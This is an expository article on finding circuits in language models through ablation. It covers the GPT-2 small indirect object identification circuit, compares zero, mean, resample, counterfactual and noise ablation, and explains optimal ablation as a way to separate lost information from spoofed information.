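# Finding circuits in language models with ablation-based importance scores

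## Circuits, tasks and the indirect object example

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that carries out one task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal components. The networks here are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers mostly look for circuits by ablation, in which they run the model with a component's value replaced to remove the information it carried. If the model then does much worse on the task, the component stays in the circuit. The wider aim, according to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), is to monitor models better and predict how they will fail.

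Much of this work developed from studying how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it is tiny compared with current systems. An example of the sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts out encoding the token and its position in the text. Twelve layers, each with two kinds of component, then add to this vector in turn.

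An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better, then uses those weights to average the positions' value vectors. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the residual stream using separate learned matrices. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

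For a given position, write $r_i$ for the residual stream after layer $i$. Then

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \text{head}_{i,k} + \text{MLP}_i ,$$

where the heads read $r_{i-1}$ and the MLP block reads $r_{i-1}$ plus the heads' outputs. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities.

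Every component only adds to the stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in the sum is an edge from the component that wrote it to the component that reads it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorised view of the transformer and trace it to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This view lets researchers intervene on one edge at a time. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Ablating all the edges out of a component is the same as ablating the component.

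GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12heads and one MLP block, which makes 144 heads and 156 components overall. If the layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer $i$ has $13i$ components before it, plus the embedding, and can receive each of these through its query, key or value. This gives 31,320 edges into the heads. Another 1,014 go into the MLP blocks and 157 into the final output, for a total of 32,491. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) notes that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so the problem quickly gets worse in larger models.

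Nobody can search such a graph exhaustively, so every method of circuit discovery needs a way to avoid doing so. The 156 components alone form about $9 \times 10^{46}$ subsets, and the number of subsets of edges has 9,781 digits. Testing parts one at a time is feasible, but the damage from removing two heads together need not equal the sum of the damage from removing each, so these tests do not determine which subset is best.

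The graph is also partly a matter of convention. Li and Janson point out that one could draw the same model with a node for every addition and multiplication. Using heads and MLP blocks as nodes is a compromise that keeps the graph small enough to work with while leaving each node simple enough that it might have a function one can describe.

### Tasks, circuits and measures

In this literature, a task is a distribution of prompts that call for the same behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the model's components or edges that researchers claim is enough to produce that behaviour. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit, run the model, and compare the result with that of the full model.

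Logit difference looks at two tokens only, the right answer and a named wrong one:

$$\text{LD}(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{right}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}(x) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} .$$

A value of zero means that the model finds the two equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) takes in the whole vocabulary. With $p$ for the full model's probabilities and $q$ for those of the ablated model,

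$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. It can be measured by the KL divergence averaged over the prompts, where lower is better. With logit difference, let $F(M)$ be the full model's average and $F(C)$ the circuit's. Faithfulness can then be measured by the gap, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, or by the share recovered, $F(C)/F(M)$. The share can be negative, and it can exceed 100% when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

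Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and take two invented circuits:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Share recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.13 |
| Circuit B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.95 | 100% | 0.33 |

Circuit B scores perfectly on logit difference, and circuit A scores poorly. A does better on KL divergence, because B has shifted most of its probability onto "the", a token that the logit difference ignores. The right measure depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. B may be enough to explain how the model chooses between two names, but it fails as an explanation of what the model predicts at this point in the sentence.

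Both measures compare the circuit with the full model. A circuit could instead be judged by how well it predicts the correct answer, but Li and Janson warn that this could favor a circuit that outperforms the model it is meant to explain. A model may give up a little accuracy on one task to make better predictions elsewhere, and a search that rewards correct answers would remove the components responsible for that trade. KL divergence from the full model avoids this problem, because no circuit can be closer to the model than the model itself. It also takes less computation to estimate, because the model's whole output distribution contains more information than a single correct token.

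### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which named the task indirect object identification (IOI). An opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of the names as its subject, and the sentence stops where the other name should come. The person giving is the subject (S) and the person receiving is the indirect object (IO).

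They built their prompts from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Names came from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so positions line up across prompts from the same template. Each template comes in two name orders. In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA order, the subject comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary" both times. Because the orders are mixed, a model that always repeated the first name, or always the second, would be right only half the time.

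The counterfactual prompts fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name is still the natural continuation, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values for every ablation from these prompts.

GPT-2 small does the task well. Over 100,000 prompts, it preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Its average probability for the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. This figure and the 99.3% can both be right if the lower one counts a prompt as correct only when the right name beats every other token, not just the other name.

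### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads mattered and also which later parts of the model they acted through. Ablating a head outright mixes these up, since everything downstream receives the changed value. So they devised path patching, which measures the effect of one sending head on one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final output, or the query, key or value input of some later heads. The procedure takes a task prompt and its three-name partner and runs the model four times:

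1. Run the three-name prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the task prompt and store its activations too.
3. Run the task prompt again, but freeze every head at its stored value from step 2, except the sender, which gets its value from step 1. Let the MLP blocks and normalisation recompute. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the task prompt a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

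Freezing the other heads in step 3 closes every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so a "path" here can include several edges of the graph. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop in logit difference means the receiver depended on task-specific information from that sender.

They started at the output and asked which heads affect the logits directly. Only a few did, all in the last layers. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

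Next, the researchers asked what the first three heads depend on. A head can take in information through its queries, keys and values. The values seemed only to copy names, and the key at the indirect object probably held little about the task because it comes so early in the sentence, so the researchers made a judgement call to focus on the queries. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

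Those four depended mainly on the values they read at the second "John", which four earlier heads supplied. Two of these earlier heads attended from the second "John" to the first. The other two attended to the token just after the first "John", a pattern characteristic of induction heads, which were known from earlier work. Induction heads rely on other heads that attend to the previous token, and another round of patching found two of these, 2.2 and 4.11. A separate search through the keys of the layer 7 and 8 heads added three weaker heads with less distinct attention patterns.

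The method is systematic at each step, but people chose which branch to follow, where to cut off small effects and how to group what remained.

### One prompt through the circuit

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table shows where they act in the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
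|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the name as a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records which token came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | marks the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers name movers off "John" |
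| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | replaces ablated name movers |

The circuit's first step occurs at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. To test whether these heads detect duplicates in general, Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10, one of the less clear-cut additions to the circuit, did not stand out on this test.

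At "went", the previous-token heads have recorded that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" match this information and attend to "went". Such heads normally continue a repeated pattern by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A", which here would mean predicting "went". In this circuit, their output instead indicates the position of the first "John", though Wang and colleagues left open how it does so.

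At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this information from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name itself or its position. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs in the original run with their outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact and 2.45 with a random name. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name gave −0.99, which means the model preferred "John", and reversing both gave −3.16. Wang and colleagues fitted the logit difference with the formula $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, in which position counts for more than twice as much as the name. Each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and an unrelated name sets $S_{\text{tok}}$ to 0. The position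 signal seems to be relative, because lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two "John"s made no difference.

The name movers do the last step by copying whatever they attend to, and on average they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's own matrices and on to the output. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John", as expected from their account of the circuit.

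The negative name movers attend in the same way as the name movers, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to instead of raising it. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against its correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would prevent a high loss when the model would otherwise have been confidently wrong.

The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had missed no copies of the three name movers, they ablated all three at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. As backup name movers, they kept the eight strongest of these heads that did not already belong to another class, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers.

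This account can be tested from the model's outputs alone. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They rightly concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the control shows that the second "Mary" caused the errors, not the extra text.

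### Its size and its standing

The 26 heads are 18% of the heads in the model. Each head counts only at the positions where it performs its function, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. With every other pair ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. Later work disputes how much the 87% depends on the ablation method.

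The figure also doesn't account for the MLP blocks, which that test left intact. The model needs these blocks for the task, since removing the first one alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and removing the other eleven together takes it to −1.1. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads that works inside an otherwise intact model.

Even so, it was the most detailed account at the time of a natural behaviour in a language model, and it soon became the usual reference for checking new methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced the search algorithm ACDC and evaluated it by how much it recovered of the circuits found in earlier manual studies. Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied one in any language model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues still tested a new method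 by whether it picked out the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed.

The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer that describes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads, but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be repeating its training data. Algorithms that work on the weights alone have a different problem. They are judged against the circuit that researchers assembled by hand, so the standard includes any mistakes the researchers made in leaving components out or putting them in. Whether the hand-made circuit should be the standard is disputed.

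## What an ablation score measures

To decide whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers run the model with and without it. Write $M$ for the full model, $M^{\setminus A}$ for the model with component $A$ ablated, and $P$ for a measure of performance averaged over the task's prompts. The importance of $A$ is then

$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M) .$$

Li and Janson take $P$ to be a loss, so a larger Δ means more damage. Their loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, so the second term is zero and Δ is the ablated model's average KL divergence, which can't be negative. For logit difference, where higher is better, importance is the drop after ablation and can have either sign. Ablating a negative name mover head in the IOI circuit changes the model's predictions, so the head's KL score is positive, but it also raises the logit difference, so the head's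 score on that measure is negative.

The ablation changes only the value of $A$, not the weights, and Δ includes the effects of that change along every path to the prediction. Δ scores $A$ on its own, so it can be small for a component that normally contributes most to the prediction if a backup head compensates for the ablation.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when $A$'s value changes slightly. This can be very different from the effect of losing the value altogether. Suppose a name mover puts nearly all its attention on "Mary". The softmax is almost flat there, so a small change to the query hardly moves the attention, and the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the query could still send the attention to "John". Li and Janson point out that averaging gradients over many prompts doesn't solve this, because each gradient is still local. Researchers use gradients anyway,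 since ablation needs a separate run for every component. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component, which allows all of them to be scored at once.

The size of an activation is an even poorer guide to a head's importance, because a head can write a large vector that is the same on every prompt or that points in a direction no later component uses.

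### Deletion and spoofing

Ablation always replaces the component's value with something, even if only zeros, and the replacement can itself do damage. Li and Janson therefore distinguish deletion, the loss of information the model needed, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information that is passed to later components.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads pass on the information that "John" is the repeated name. Deletion would replace their outputs with values that carry no information about which name was repeated. The name movers would then favor neither name, and one would expect a logit difference near zero. Spoofing would replace the outputs with those from a sentence in which "Mary" is the repeated name. The name movers would then shift their attention away from "Mary", and the model would answer "John". Wang and colleagues did something close to spoofing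 when they reversed both the name and the position signal in these heads, which pushed the logit difference far below zero.

Spoofing can also put the model into a state that no input would produce. The replacement might mark a repeated name at a position where the rest of the residual stream encodes the word "store". Later components never received this combination in training, so we have no reason to expect sensible output from them.

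The two effects can differ greatly in size. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that has two possible inputs, gives each a different label with certainty, and relies entirely on $A$ to tell them apart. If the classifier loses the information in $A$ and predicts as well as possible without it, it gives each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If $A$ instead takes the value belonging to the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite.

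Both effects raise Δ, and the score doesn't separate them, so a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If Δ is low, the model did well without whatever information the ablation removed, despite anything the replacement inserted. If Δ is high, the model needed the removed information, the replacement disrupted its computation, or both.

### What each replacement removes

**Zero ablation** replaces the component's value with a vector of zeros, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. This removes even the part of its contribution that is the same on every prompt, which later components may have learned to rely on during training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. It is also often out of distribution, meaning outside the range of values that occur when the model runs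 normally. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes an exception for networks trained with layer dropout, which skips layers at random so that the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would measure deletion well in networks trained with dropout, but warn that such training also encourages a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes its behaviour harder to localise.

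Zero ablation is still common because it is simple and needs no second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying models that score answers. It includes zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of answers, with a warning that the method is out of distribution by construction. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

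**Mean ablation** replaces the value with its average over a stated set of prompts. Miller and colleagues point out that this removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. For example, if every prompt is an IOI sentence, the average can still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name.

Even an average can leak information about a particular prompt. Li and Janson averaged separately at each token position, over 20,000 prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so the average there can be close to one prompt's own value. To avoid this, they used one pooled average for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

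**Resample ablation** replaces an activation with its value on another prompt, drawn independently from the same task. Like mean ablation, it keeps what is constant across the task's prompts and removes information specific to the current one. But it also inserts information specific to the other prompt, which may agree with or contradict the current prompt, so researchers average over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* stresses that this differs from mean ablation. Mean ablation averages the activations before running the model, while resample ablation runs the model with each activation and averages the effects.

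Resample ablation does more damage when the prompts are less alike. Li and Janson compared IOI with Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. Resample ablation did relatively little damage on Greater-Than, where all the prompts share one template. It did much more on IOI, where the prompts come from several templates and two of them can differ at almost every position.

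**Counterfactual ablation** replaces an activation with its value on a paired prompt, which removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts can reveal components that deal with the person, but not components whose only role is to establish that the answer is a country, because those behave the same way in both prompts.

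A component's score therefore depends on the pair of prompts. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the indirect object's name and its position. Swapping the two names throughout changes only the name. Using three unrelated names also removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component responds to and broad ones for confirming that a circuit is complete.

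**Gaussian noise** ablation usually adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as a person's name, at the start of the model. The noise obscures the identity of those tokens, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and spreads through the later layers. Because it doesn't replace the embeddings, some of the original information can survive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results are very sensitive to the amount of noise, since with slightly less, the model may still answer correctly.

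Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial when it is not. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the paired prompt depends on the original. Gaussian noise is also partial. A total ablation need only remove information that distinguishes one prompt from another, so mean ablation is total even though it keeps what all the prompts have in common. It would become partial if researchers computed a separate mean for each template, since the replacement would then depend on the prompt's template.

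A partial ablation can understate a component's importance, because the information it leaves in place may still help the model with the task. But counterfactual ablation is less likely to insert a value that conflicts with the rest of the model's activations, because the original and counterfactual prompts share most of their tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each have a component that takes the value 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half. The first model outputs the component's value, and the second outputs that value's distance from 10. For each, the loss is the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the full model's.

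| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the value | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Output is the distance from 10 | 81 | 1 | 0 |

In the first model, replacing the value with a constant $c$ costs $(9-c)^2$ on half of the prompts and $(11-c)^2$ on the rest, which averages to

$$1 + (10 - c)^2 .$$

Replacing the component with a constant $c$ gives an average loss of at least 1, the component's variance. Zero ablation sets $c = 0$ and gives a loss of 101. Mean ablation sets $c = 10$ and reaches the minimum of 1. Resample ablation draws the right value half of the time, for a loss of 0, and the wrong value the other half, for a loss of $2^2 = 4$, so its average loss is 2. The loss from deletion is the minimum of 1, and spoofing adds 100 under zero ablation and 1 under resample ablation.

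The second model's output is 1 on every prompt, because 9 and 11 are equally far from 10. The model never uses the difference between them, so resample ablation gives the component a score of 0. Mean ablation inserts 10, a value the component never takes, and the output drops from 1 to 0, giving a score of 1. Zero ablation raises the output to 10, giving a score of $9^2 = 81$. Both of these nonzero scores come entirely from spoofing. Inserting 9 on every prompt would give a score of 0, and optimal ablation is based on choosing such a constant.

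Mean ablation thus gives the same score to a component whose variation determines the whole output and to one whose variation has no effect. Gradients don't distinguish the two either, because in both models the gradient has an absolute value of 1 at 9 and at 11.

Li and Janson show that if the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance, no constant replacement gives a lower loss than the component's average. The first model meets these conditions, but the second doesn't, because distance from 10 is not linear. The attention and MLP layers downstream of most components in a transformer are not linear either.

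### Six choices in an ablation experiment

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The table shows the choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested the IOI circuit, and those used in the search algorithm ACDC.

| Choice | Some options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
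| Granularity | heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | node, edge, path | node | edge |
| Value | zero, mean, resample, counterfactual, noise | mean over counterfactual prompts | counterfactual |
| Token positions | all, or specific ones | specific | all |
| Direction | ablate clean values, or restore them | ablate | ablate |
| Set | the circuit, or its complement | complement | complement |

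A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output. Ablating a path isolates its influence from that of all the others, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ablating every path often takes too much compute.

Values can be patched in two directions. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and insert values from a counterfactual one to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient. Researchers run the counterfactual prompt and insert clean values to see what restores the behaviour.

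Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising need not find the same components. Suppose that component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply clean information. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C, because denoising A or B alone leaves the other with its counterfactual value. Now suppose that C needs clean information from either A or B, as when one is a backup for the other. Noising finds only C, because noising A or B alone leaves the other working. Denoising any of the three restores the behaviour, so denoising finds them all.

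Researchers can either ablate or restore, and can do so to the circuit or to everything else, which gives four tests. Ablating the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, while ablating everything else should preserve it. Restoring clean values in the circuit during a counterfactual run should bring the behaviour back, while restoring them everywhere else should not. The second and third tests both compare the circuit with the full model, but they are not equivalent. When researchers restore clean values in the circuit's nodes, those values can still pass along edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

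### Noise compared with counterfactual prompts

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of Gaussian noise and counterfactual prompts. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they either replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, which makes the other answer correct, or added noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured how much of the original answer came back. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

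The two methods detected different heads. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, swapping the name detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two negative name movers. Adding noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers and a duplicate-token head that swapping missed. All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so neither method picked heads at random, but each would have missed much of the circuit.

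Noise also gave duplicate-token head 0.10 a score with the wrong sign, as if the head made the model worse at the task. Under noise, the head lost most of its attention to the first mention of the subject. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the head is especially vulnerable because it is in the first layer and takes the noisy embedding directly as input.

Noise disrupted the name movers in a similar way. Their attention to the indirect object fell from 0.58 to 0.26, with another 0.21 on the first mention of the subject. After a swap, they behaved normally with the roles of the two names reversed. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. If noise had removed only the information about the repeated name, restoring that information should have worked about as well in both cases.

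The choice of method also affected claims about where models store facts. Researchers had used noise to argue that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers recall facts such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but no clear peak there when they swapped in another landmark. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the swap gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that the noise results are illusory.

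The results also depended on which names Zhang and Nanda altered and how they measured performance. When they altered the first two names instead of the third, almost every technique found all three name movers. After a swap, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head could lower it only slightly further. When they used three unrelated names, the probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither negative name mover using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

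Zhang and Nanda recommended using counterfactual prompts wherever suitable pairs exist and measuring effects by logit difference. They described their evidence that noise disrupts the model as tentative. Their experiments used models of up to six billion parameters and only restored clean values, without testing what happens when those values are ablated in a clean run.

### Activations outside the natural distribution

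Zhang and Nanda inferred from attention patterns that noise had pushed the model outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured such shifts directly for three other interventions. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations. The second replaces an activation with a reconstruction from a small number of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search, re-expresses activations in learned coordinates and swaps some of these coordinates between prompts. For each intervention, the researchers estimated the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance points must move to turn one cloud of activations into another. The altered activations were always further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

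These measurements don't cover zero, mean or resample ablation, but Grant and colleagues also give a geometric argument that applies more widely. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same problem arises for every convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Replacing one head's output while leaving the others alone is a similar operation, so the resulting combination may never occur naturally, even if the inserted value does.

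Li and Janson think almost every ablation is out of distribution by this standard, because a model's internal values nearly determine one another. The label is therefore of little use for choosing between methods.

The departure is harmless if later computation ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh ,$$

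and the result is the same however long $v$ is. Distance is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the worked example, changing 9 to 11 moves the component twice as far as changing 9 to 10, but in the model that computes distance from 10, only the smaller change affects the output. Staying within the natural distribution is no guarantee either. An S-inhibition output from a prompt that repeats "Mary" is a natural value, but it still misleads the name movers when the prompt repeats "John".

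An altered activation does harm when it switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small classifier with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if any unit is active and to class B otherwise. Natural inputs from either class never activate the third unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input from class B changed the answer to A, but only because it activated the third unit. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had worked through the network's usual mechanism, although both units that normally identify class A were inactive.

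Such an effect can also go unnoticed when an intervention is tested in too few contexts. In an extended version of the classifier, the same intervention had the intended result in some contexts and produced an unrelated third answer in others. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the activations and test the interventions in a range of contexts, though nobody can test every context.

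Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim. A shift that doesn't change the final output may still alter activations in the layers before it. That matters for a claim about how those layers work, but not for a claim that the component doesn't affect the answer.

For circuits, researchers can at least check whether the damage exceeds what they would get by disturbing any similar set of components. Li and Subramani ablate the circuit, then ablate a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks from outside it. They subtract one accuracy from the other and divide by the full model's accuracy:

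$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})} .$$

A positive result means that ablating the circuit lowers performance more than ablating the random set. The comparison corrects for the general effect of removing that much of the model, but not for spoofing specific to the circuit's own components, such as a false signal about which name was repeated.

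## Optimal ablation and the case for one standard

Zero, mean and resample ablation can each add spoofing damage, so the same component can get very different scores depending on which one is used. Li and Janson propose replacing the component's value with the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. In an earlier abstract of the same work, *Optimal ablation for model internals*, they argued explicitly that researchers should adopt it.

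### The argument

Li and Janson start from a question. How well could the model have done on the task without this component, at best? They then fix what each part of the question means:

1. Performance is closeness to the full model's own predictions, averaged over the task's prompts.
2. Only the component's value may change. The weights and everything else in the model stay as they are.
3. The new value must carry no information about the prompt. In other words, the ablation must be total.
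4. Among all replacements that meet these conditions, importance is the damage done by the one that leaves the model performing best.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose two replacements both remove all the information the component carries about the prompt, but the model does worse with one than with the other. The missing information can't explain the difference, because both replacements remove it. Li and Janson conclude that the extra damage is spoofing, caused by what the worse replacement inserted.

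The first condition compares the ablated model's predictions with the full model's predictions, not with the correct answers. To show the difference, Li and Janson imagine a model that works out a nearly perfect answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but makes them no better or worse on average. An explanation that ignored the noise would leave out part of what the model does, but a comparison with the correct answers would not reveal the omission.

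The two measures would nearly agree if the model's probabilities were close to the true ones. Li and Janson doubt this is true of GPT-2, because larger models have a loss more than 1 unit lower.

The choice matters more when researchers fit the replacement. A constant fitted to the correct answers might make the model better at the task, which would make the component's importance negative.

### The optimal constant and why nothing beats it

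Write $M_A(x, a)$ for the model's output on prompt $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$. The average loss from using the same $a$ on every prompt is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence from the full model's output. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that minimises $g$, and the component's importance is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$.

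No total ablation can give a lower score. Let $V$ be the replacement value under some other total ablation:

1. If $V$ is a constant, as in zero or mean ablation, its score is $g(V)$. This is at least $g(a^*)$, because $a^*$ minimises $g$.
2. If $V$ is random, as in resample ablation, consider the occasions on which it takes some particular value $a$. Since $V$ is independent of the prompt, the prompts on those occasions are an ordinary sample from the task, so the average loss is $g(a)$.
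3. The overall score is the average of $g(V)$ over all the values that $V$ can take. None of these is below $g(a^*)$, so their average isn't either.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_V[g(V)] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}} .$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the rest of the model works, but it does require the replacement value to be independent of the prompt. Otherwise, one could insert the component's own value each time, and the model's performance would not change. Counterfactual ablation removes only part of the component's information about the prompt, so it could in principle give a lower score than optimal ablation.

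In the earlier worked example, the optimal score is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Li and Janson attribute any excess over the optimal score under another total ablation, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, entirely to spoofing.

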